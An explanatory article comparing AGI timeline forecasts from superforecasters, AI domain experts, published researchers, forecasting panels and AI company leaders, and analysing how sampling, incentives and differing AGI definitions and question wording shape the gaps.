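# Why generalist superforecasters have placed AGI later than AI researchers and lab insiders

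## Who are the superforecasters, and whom do they disagree with?

Superforecasters are people who ranked at the top of large forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. Since 2022 researchers have also asked them a much longer-range question: when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, will arrive. In 2022 their typical forecast was more than a decade later than that of a small group of AI specialists, and far later than the dates heads of AI companies now give. By spring 2026 the gap with a mixed panel of experts had closed, but the gap with the company heads remained large. Definitions of AGI vary enough between surveys to change the dates, so two forecasts that look far apart may describe different events.

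### The tournament

The name "superforecasters" comes from a contest funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's research-funding arm. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran four yearly tournaments in which university teams competed to put the most accurate probabilities on world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. Thousands of its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

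Tetlock had already spent years scoring professionals' predictions. His 2005 study gathered about 29,000 forecasts from 284 subject-matter experts, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues concede in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the experts were anonymous and had no prize to compete for, so the study measured how they usually performed rather than the best they could do. The IARPA contest was meant to find out how accurate forecasters could be.

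The project recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). They were also 83% male and 76% American. Popular accounts often focus on volunteers such as the Brooklyn filmmaker, retired pipe installer and former ballroom dancer mentioned in the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*.

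After the first year the project put its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, into five elite teams of 12. They were the first superforecasters. In the second year these teams beat every other group by a wide margin, although some experts the project consulted had expected the lucky winners to fall back towards the average. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019), *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. That is far more than luck would explain, though the elite teams also gave their members keener colleagues and more shared information than other volunteers had. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

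### How the scoring works, and how far ahead it reaches

IARPA measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, where an outcome counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. One tournament question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance that he would leave would score (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if he left and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if he stayed. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5 whatever happens.

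Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks the chance is 70%, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.42, while saying 90% gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.50, which is worse. The project averaged these scores over every day that a question stayed open, so a forecaster who reached the right answer early did better than one who reached it near the end.

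In its first two years the tournament closed 199 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Topics included the price of Brent crude, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. Mellers and colleagues split the second-year scores by when people made their forecasts, using only questions open for at least a month. In a question's first week superforecasters had an average error score of 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week the figures were 0.07 and 0.26. Superforecasters did better in both weeks, but their error was more than three times as high in the first week, even though that was typically only a few months before the question closed.

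AGI forecasts reach decades ahead. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty, so the project's data give no direct evidence about long-range questions on AI. He still thinks the habits it uncovered are general truth-finding skills worth imitating. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, researchers who built the method, are also cautious about extending it this far. Their *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls tournaments "misaligned" with forecasting existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A forecast that something will happen by 2050 can't be given a Brier score until it happens or 2050 arrives.

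The limited evidence on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting is discouraging. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs most of the surveys that compare superforecasters with experts, checked participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions against their views of risks by 2100. It found correlations close to zero. The test is indirect, because those views were about catastrophe rather than dates. AI has meanwhile caught up on short-range questions. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that an AI had won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and that an analysis by the institute in July had suggested parity between AI systems and superforecasters. The cup has a four-month horizon, so the win doesn't show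 how well AI can forecast over years.

### Medians, base rates and the two views

A forecaster's *median year* for AGI is the year by which she gives it a 50% chance of having arrived. If she gives a 25% chance of arrival by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2090, her median year is 2050, her 25th *percentile* is 2035 and her 75th is 2090. Headlines nearly always report only the median, which leaves out her 25% chance of AGI by 2035. For a group, the usual figure is the middle value of its members' median years, so a panel with a median of 2050 can easily include people whose own median is 2030.

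A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the current one, and the *base rate* is how often the event occurred among them. If 12 of 40 comparable ceasefires broke down within a year, the base rate of breakdown is 30%. Forecasters take the *outside view* when they forecast from a base rate, and the *inside view* when they reason from the particulars of the case, such as the two commanders' characters and the state of their supplies.

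Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's popular account of the project, uses the example of whether North and South Korea will fight a war that kills more than 1,000 people in the next ten years. A poor forecaster goes by a feeling ("North Korea is pretty crazy") and says 90%. Someone starting from the outside view would notice that the two states have fought no war on that scale since the 1953 armistice, begin with a low number, and then ask what is different now. Tetlock recommends this order, and some data support his advice. When the project asked trained forecasters to label the principles they had used, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy, according to Kokotajlo.

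The first step, choosing a reference class, is hard for AGI. It has never happened, and people can defend very different reference classes for it, such as past technologies that enthusiasts promised too soon or the last fifteen years of AI benchmarks. Mellers and colleagues acknowledge that some events have no reference class because they have never occurred, and that forecasters must then state a degree of belief based on the evidence they have.

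### The people on the other side

Press reports and forum arguments often contrast superforecasters with "the experts", a label used for at least four groups. People join each group in a different way, which may bias the group's answers.

*Domain experts* are the specialists whom the Forecasting Research Institute invites into its own studies. The first of these studies was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of June to October 2022, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters assessed threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Analysts decided who counted as an expert from publication records and work history. According to readers who discussed the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and cited the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI catastrophe as one of its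 main concerns, against 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Both percentages cover experts in all fields, not just AI, but they suggest a sample of people who already took extreme risks seriously and had the patience to argue about them for months. That would probably make their AGI dates earlier than those of AI specialists at large. Since 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a larger and more mixed group to which it returns with new questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

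*Published AI researchers* are authors at the leading machine-learning conferences, thousands of whom are surveyed by the research project AI Impacts. They are the least filtered of the four groups and include academics with no stake in AGI, although people still choose whether to reply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists framing effects and anchoring among the weaknesses of such surveys. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that steers people towards work on AI risk, adds that a researcher can publish for years on one type of algorithm without ever thinking hard about trends across the field. It is difficult to say whether this makes their forecasts earlier or later.

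*Lab insiders* lead or work for the companies that build the most capable models. Their bias is the easiest to guess, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join such a company, and predicting that it will arrive soon helps raise money. 80,000 Hours still does not dismiss their forecasts, because insiders see the next generation of systems before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though they have been too optimistic over the longer run.

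*Timelines specialists* work outside the labs and study when advanced AI will arrive. The best known are Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an outstanding record, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. People who think AGI is seventy years off have little reason to spend a career forecasting its arrival, so this group too should lean early. It also overlaps with the other categories. Samotsvety's members are superforecasters in the ordinary sense, so the superforecasters with later dates need the qualifier "generalist". Eli Lifland has been a leader of Samotsvety and a forecaster on *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project for AI Impacts, later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project.

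The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fits none of the four. Nearly 2,000 people have forecast on its AGI question, and 80,000 Hours suspects they are unusually keen on AI.

The generalist superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on questions that looked months ahead, where things often stay as they are. One of the project's first training modules warned volunteers against predicting too much change. Tetlock and colleagues found that tournament forecasters both over-reacted and under-reacted to news, and that under-reacting was the more harmful error. If the best forecasters also tend to under-react, they would be slow to move their AGI dates earlier when AI progress speeds up.

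### What might explain the gap

Hearing each other's arguments did little to bring the two sides together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the XPT spent four months trying to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially moved the other. The institute then brought together 22 people from the two extremes of opinion on AI risk, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project. They too converged very little, as the institute's research director told Luisa Rodriguez in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. This group was debating extinction rather than AGI dates, but much of their disagreement was about how soon the danger would come. Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would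 outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100.

Karger offered two possible reasons why superforecasters saw less risk than experts: the superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, or the experts may be biased. Either could also help explain why superforecasters expect AGI later, but there are competing explanations. Superforecasters may have been given a more demanding definition of AGI. They may start from historical base rates, in which transformative technologies are rare and late. Some may expect regulation and slow adoption to hold AI back after the laboratory work is done, and include that delay in their dates. A forecaster who gives substantial probability to the 2080s, or to never, also ends up with a later median even if she thinks the 2030s quite likely. Superforecasters may have known too little about machine learning to see how fast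 the field was moving. And they may discount what lab insiders claim because insiders profit from being believed.

These causes can operate together, but they matter differently when deciding whom to trust. A late date that comes from ignorance of the technology is a mistake, and should change as the forecaster learns more. If the date is late only because the forecaster defines AGI more strictly, it doesn't conflict with the earlier dates.

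## How large has the gap been, and does it still exist?

### The 2022 tournament

The usually quoted 14-year gap comes from one question in the XPT. The tournament's 169 participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written arguments with teammates. Brier scores for long-run questions would come decades too late, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which pays people for correctly predicting other forecasters' answers. They also gave prizes for good written reasoning. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* calls the results the first incentivised forecasts of AI timelines from superforecasters. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

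The question concerned "advanced AI", which the organisers defined as a single system that could pass four tests: get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions competently across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median year was 2060 and the AI domain experts' was 2046. Both groups were very unsure. The typical superforecaster gave a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120, while the typical AI expert gave the same chances for 2029 and 2100. Each group's median was therefore well inside the other's range.

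The organisers also asked how likely it was that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. For 2030 the superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 9%. For 2050 the figures were 20.5% and 46%, and for 2100 they were about 75% and 87%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures crosses 50% around 2077 for the superforecasters and 2055 for the AI experts, a gap of roughly 22 years.

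### What such small samples can bear

Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered the question about advanced AI, but only nine AI domain experts did. On the Bostrom question, 27 to 32 superforecasters and five experts answered.

The median of five answers is the third-highest, so one person's change of mind can shift it a long way. If the five were a random draw from all AI specialists, there would be a 1 in 16 chance (2 × ½⁵) that they all fell on the same side of the specialists' true median, so the range from the lowest answer to the highest would be only a 94% confidence interval. With nine people, the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest gives about the same level of confidence. With 33 superforecasters, the middle 13 answers are enough. The experts were also not a random draw, since many came from circles already worried about AI.

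The AI experts also moved further apart over the tournament's four months of discussion, while the superforecasters converged. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' spread fell by 42% and the five experts' spread roughly tripled, though with five people a single large revision could produce most of that increase.

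Hadshar also reports a survey with a larger sample, run after the tournament from November 2022 to February 2023. In it, 78 superforecasters and 23 AI domain experts gave the probability of AGI by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or an equally profound economic change. The superforecasters' median was 13%, only seven points below the AI experts' 20%, though the survey offered no incentives and its wording set a higher bar for AGI.

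The direction of the 2022 gap is fairly certain, because the specialists gave higher probabilities or earlier dates than the superforecasters on all of these questions. Its size is less certain. The 14-year figure is based on only nine specialists, so it is weak evidence of how far superforecasters were from AI experts in general. The wider group of 23 or 24 experts from all the tournament's fields also had a median of 2046, but that group includes the nine.

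### Where published researchers stood

A much larger sample of AI researchers gave almost the same date as the superforecasters that year. Katja Grace led AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team asks respondents when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they call *high-level machine intelligence*. AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), based on a survey with 738 respondents, gives a 50% chance of it within 37 years, by 2059. The team's later paper gives the 2022 figure as 2060.

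The match with the superforecasters' 2060 is partly coincidence. Grace's team fits a probability curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. The headline date is where the combined curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the median respondent's date. The survey's target is also harder to meet than the XPT's four tests because, as the blogger Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*, it covers all tasks, including physical ones. The researchers might well have given an earlier year if they had answered the XPT's question. Even so, nothing in the 2022 data suggests that the superforecasters' dates were decades later than the ordinary machine-learning author's.

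In 2022, the much earlier dates came from people who spent their time thinking about when advanced AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra had built a model that estimates when companies could afford enough computing power to train *transformative AI*, software with an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Her median that year was 2040. When the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of her inputs with the superforecasters' forecasts and kept the rest, the median was about 2080. On the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus crowd's median was 2028 for a weak version of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. The XPT's criteria were harder to meet than the weak version's and easier than the strong one's, which suggests that the Metaculus crowd expected AGI 20 to 32 years earlier than the superforecasters did.

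Samotsvety makes the clearest contrast because its members are also superforecasters. In January 2023 they gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which puts their median around 2042. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Some of the 18-year difference from the generalists may reflect new evidence, since Samotsvety forecast three months after the XPT closed, when ChatGPT was already out.

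### Researchers move earlier

The ESPAI date was 2061 in 2016 and had barely changed by 2022. In October 2023 the combined forecast of 1,714 respondents was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 forecast. The next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, put the date at 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site.

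For the 2024 round, the team invited people at 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (a response rate of about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. They think researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey finds its names. People inside the companies tend to give earlier dates, so a fuller sample might have given a date earlier than 2042. But researchers asked about automating every *occupation* rather than every task gave 2098, and the team can't fully explain the difference.

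A newer but much weaker poll of researchers dates from October 2026, when the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, so the median respondent expected it around 2029 to 2031. Cybernews defined AGI loosely, as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. More than half of the respondents also said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, which seems inconsistent with such early dates, so I would put little weight on them.

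### The 2026 panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that puts the same questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public. Its experts are a broader group than the nine AI specialists in the XPT. Of the 277 experts who replied to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 did research at think tanks and 60 were economists, together more than half. Another 63 were computer scientists, and 57 worked in industry. The wave also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

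Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI directly. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters both put the chance before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

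Those medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so the unconditional medians are later. The median expert gave a conditional probability of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If she also gave an 80% chance to AGI before 2100, her overall probability of AGI by 2050 would be 40%. She would reach an even chance overall when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), around 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' unconditional median would also be later than 2047, so comparing 2047 with the XPT's 2060 makes their shift look larger than it was. However, the new definition is more demanding than the XPT's four tests, which makes the shift look smaller.

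A three-year difference between the groups is too small to mean much, so they now appear to agree. The median expert put the middle 50% of their probability between 2039 and 2065, and if about as many superforecasters answered as in Wave 2, a few changed forecasts could reverse the order of the two medians.

A question that the institute asked in summer 2025 and again in Wave 8 gives better evidence that superforecasters have changed their views. Panellists forecast what level AI would reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are a 7, a "technology of the decade", and electricity is an 8, a "technology of the century". Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the two groups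 halved in nine months.

Superforecasters also expected slightly faster progress than the experts on a narrower question in Wave 8, about AI models' *time horizon*. The evaluation group METR uses this term for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. The median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and the median expert by 2030.

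The institute's next wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding. Its highlights did not repeat the AGI question, and the institute announced that the following wave would cover the benefits of AI. The XPT's superforecasters had been much less worried about harm from AI than its experts, but the order had reversed on one question. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, against 62% for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). That threshold is far lower than those in the extinction and mass-death questions on which the XPT groups had disagreed, so the result doesn't show that their views of those risks have converged.

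### Dates from inside the companies

AI company leaders rarely define AGI, and their statements are individual remarks rather than survey answers. 80,000 Hours summarises them as predicting AGI in two to five years, which would be 2027 to 2030 if counted from January 2025. As of that month, it interpreted them as giving a 25% chance of AGI by 2026.

More recent statements tend to name a narrower milestone. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it repeated in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and it covers only one kind of work, so OpenAI could meet it while AI still fell short of the best lawyers, accountants and managers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given a forecast. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about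 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, which leaves about a 40% chance that it takes longer.

Insiders' dates have moved later as well as earlier. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares successive forecasts from the same sources, using a loose common definition: AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Metaculus crowd were among those whose dates moved later between 2025 and 2026. Then everyone in the comparison who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Metaculus's median for its own four-part definition of AGI was 2033 in February 2026, and its question list showed October 2032 by late July.

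The AI Futures Project, which is not part of an AI lab, forecasts a series of milestones. The earliest is an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In his simplest 2026 estimate, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that AI already makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

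The project's closest equivalent to AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, comes later in its forecasts than an automated coder. Its forecasters also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions or voluntary pauses, whereas LEAP panellists have to allow for both.

### The dates side by side

| Group | Date of survey or statement | Target | Median year | Sample size |
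|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, XPT | June–October 2022 | Advanced AI (four tests) | 2060 | 32–34 |
| AI domain experts, XPT | June–October 2022 | Advanced AI (four tests) | 2046 | 9 |
| Published AI researchers, ESPAI | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 2059 or 2060 | 738 (whole survey) |
| Published AI researchers, ESPAI | October 2023 | Same | 2047 | 1,714 |
| Published AI researchers, ESPAI | December 2024 | Same | 2042 | 1,580 (whole survey) |
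| Superforecasters, LEAP | April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees AGI exists, given that this happens before 2100 | 2047 | 58 in Wave 2 |
| Experts, LEAP | April–May 2026 | Same | 2050 | 277 in Wave 2 |
| Metaculus crowd | February 2026 | Four-part AGI definition, including robotics | 2033 | Nearly 2,000 |
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | AGI, undefined | 2027–2030 (range, not a median) | Individual statements |
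| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | One company |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project | 2026 | Automated coder, at the fastest feasible pace | Before 2030 | 1 |

Superforecasters no longer give later dates than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. This is partly because superforecasters changed their forecasts, as their answers to the repeated Richter scale question show. The institute also asked different experts. The XPT used nine AI specialists with an interest in catastrophic risk, while LEAP's panel has more economists and think-tank staff than computer scientists. Such a panel would probably have given later dates than the nine specialists in 2022. Nobody asked one the XPT's question then, so it is impossible to say how much of the 14-year gap closed because superforecasters changed their minds.

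Superforecasters and published AI researchers used to differ very little, but a gap may have opened between them. The researchers' forecast of 2042 was made 16 months before the superforecasters' forecast of 2047, and it is for a harder target that includes physical work. If the researchers' forecasts have kept moving earlier since December 2024, the gap is now more than five years. The comparison is fragile because ESPAI's question is only whether machines could do the work, while LEAP requires a commercial product that a panel majority recognises as AGI. It is also fragile because the researchers' answer for all occupations was 2098.

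The gap between superforecasters and AI company leaders is still wide. The median LEAP expert gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century, or about 20% without that assumption. Superforecasters are only a few years earlier at the median. In January 2025, company leaders were talking about a date no later than 2030. Taken at face value, the difference is nearly two decades, but the milestones that Clark and OpenAI name are too narrow to show how much of it would remain if everyone defined AGI the same way.

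## How much of the gap comes from definitions and question wording?

Forecasters who give a date for AGI may mean anything from a machine that passes four tests to one that does every job humans do. Changing the definition can move a single group's forecast by several decades, more than the gap between superforecasters and AI company leaders. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by researchers at some thirty institutions, argues that the lack of a concrete definition obscures how far today's specialised systems are from human-level ones.

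People disagree about how to apply even a published definition. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed around the end of 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition, or nearly did. In January 2026 Cotra replied that the model did not meet it, because it could not do useful things such as run a vending machine at a profit. She thinks people read phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways, and she tries to avoid the term AGI.

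### The targets, from easiest to hardest

| Target | What a system must do | Physical work | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test and the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games | No | Someone runs the tests |
| XPT, advanced AI | Pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, learn an Atari game | No | Someone runs the tests and publishes the result |
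| AI Futures Project, automated coder | Be worth more to the leading AI company than all its human software engineers | No | Nothing |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass a Turing test and programming interviews, answer expert-level questions, assemble a Lego set | Yes | Someone runs the tests |
| XPT, Bostrom question | Convince Nick Bostrom that it is AGI | Unspecified | Bostrom affirms it |
| Anthropic, powerful AI | Match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines | No | Nothing |
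| LEAP, AGI | Beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Commercial release, at no more than five times human cost; most panellists agree |
| XPT follow-up survey, AGI | Substitute fully and cheaply for human labour, or transform the world as profoundly | Yes | Nothing, or an equal transformation |
| ESPAI, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than humans | Yes | Nothing |
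| ESPAI, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans | Yes | Nothing |
| XPT follow-up survey, transformative AI | Raise world output more than 15% above its previous peak within a year | In practice, yes | Wide adoption |

Only part of this order follows logically from the definitions. The XPT's test falls between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty because it includes some of the general question's criteria but omits its robotics requirement. 80,000 Hours lists the XPT superforecasters under the same definition as Metaculus's general question, which makes their target look harder than it was.

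80,000 Hours considers Metaculus's general question too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. A system could pass every test and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Some XPT forecasters doubted that anyone would aim for the exact combination of four tests in their own question, and one team pointed out that researchers might choose a game other than *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which case the question might never resolve.

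The automated coder requires great skill in a narrow range of work, so its place in the table is a judgement, as is that of "powerful AI", Anthropic's term. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected, by 2027, systems with the intellectual capabilities of "Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". That is a higher standard of skill than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional, but it covers fewer kinds of work. A system could match the best chemists and mathematicians and still do poorly at social work or tax advice. LEAP's target also excludes any model that a company keeps for its own use.

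The Forecasting Research Institute words the LEAP target in two ways in its post on Wave 8. The main text gives the 90th-percentile standard, with a cost limit. A footnote to "AGI timelines" gives the first year in which a commercial system "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote requires more skill, but it has no cost limit and allows failure in a few whole occupations. An AI at the 95th percentile in every profession would meet only the main text's standard, while one that beat the world's best at nearly all office work but performed poorly as a judge would meet only the footnote's. The main text's version is more detailed and is probably what panellists read, so the medians of 2047 and 2050 most likely refer to it.

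The XPT's forecasters treated transformative AI, measured as 15% growth, as by far the hardest target they were given. Cotra argues, and Hadshar repeats, that it should be easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence, because machines that merely complement workers could transform the economy without beating humans at every task. But 15% growth requires firms and governments to put the technology to use, as well as a capable machine.

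### The same forecasters on different targets

A gap between two groups' forecasts can come from differences in what they believe or in what they were asked to forecast. Comparing one group's answers to several questions removes the differences in belief, or most of them.

The XPT's superforecasters put advanced AI at 2060, which implies better than even odds by 2070. For Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists, a straight line between their 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives about 42% by 2070. In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AI that fully substitutes for human labour by 2070 and a 3.8% chance of 15% economic growth. The probability of "AGI" by 2070 among superforecasters therefore ranged from over 50% to under 4%, depending on the definition.

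More superforecasters answered the follow-up than the tournament question, but those who answered both also had a median of 2060 for advanced AI. ChatGPT came out while the follow-up was running, which should have made their forecasts earlier if it had any effect.

The AI specialists' answers fell even more steeply. Their median date for advanced AI was 2046, but they gave only a 20% chance of full substitution by 2070. Much of the gap between early and late dates therefore comes from differences between the targets, which both groups see in much the same way.

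Some of the gap is noise from inconsistent answers. The superforecasters gave 3.8% for transformative AI by 2070 and 3% for growth above 15% by 2100, while the AI specialists gave 15% and 5%. Both questions describe the same event, so if every respondent had been consistent, the median for 2100 could not have been lower than the median for 2070. Errors of this kind are large enough to make a comparison between 4% and 15% unreliable, but they don't explain a fall from over 50% to 13%.

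AI Impacts found an even larger effect among published researchers. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their 2016 date for machines that could do every *task* was 2061, but their date for every *occupation* was 2138. Katja Grace regarded these as two ways of asking the same thing. The gap was 69 years in 2023, which puts occupations at 2116, and 56 years in the latest round.

An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured people still working in a few roles, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about either question. The order of the questions may matter too, since respondents were asked about particular occupations before they were asked about all of them. Alexander's explanation is that many of these researchers build vision systems or robot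 arms and had never thought about the question in these terms, so they formed opinions on the spot, and small changes in wording shifted those opinions a lot.

The same respondents' answers conflict elsewhere. In 2023 they gave a 25% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, even though high-level machine intelligence would include that ability. The two figures come from different ways of combining answers, which may explain part of the conflict.

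In LEAP's Wave 8, superforecasters and experts both expect a gap of about 20 years between a system that usually finishes a day's programming and one that outperforms good professionals in every office job. Superforecasters expect the two systems in 2028 and 2047, and experts expect them in 2030 and 2050. If the first system counts as AGI, superforecasters expect AGI in about two years.

AGI as LEAP defines it may also be harder to reach than a very large effect on society. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at level 9 or 10 on the Technological Richter Scale, alongside agriculture and the rise of humans. The median expert's forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Comparing an average with a figure based on medians is rough, but many panellists seem to think AI could transform society before it meets LEAP's definition. In 2022, by contrast, the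 XPT's forecasters thought economic transformation was much less likely than AGI.

### How the form of a question moves the answer

Researchers can ask for the year in which an event reaches a 50% chance, or for its chance by a given year. A consistent forecaster would give matching answers. In the 2016 survey, respondents asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of mastering an image-recognition task said 2020. When the question was how likely this was by 2026, the answer was 50%. The change in framing alone moved the 50% date six years later.

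In the XPT, participants gave a year for advanced AI, but they gave probabilities at fixed years for Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. Their dates for the two were about 17 years apart (2060 and roughly 2077). Part of that difference may come from the question format rather than the definitions, and the data can't be used to separate the two.

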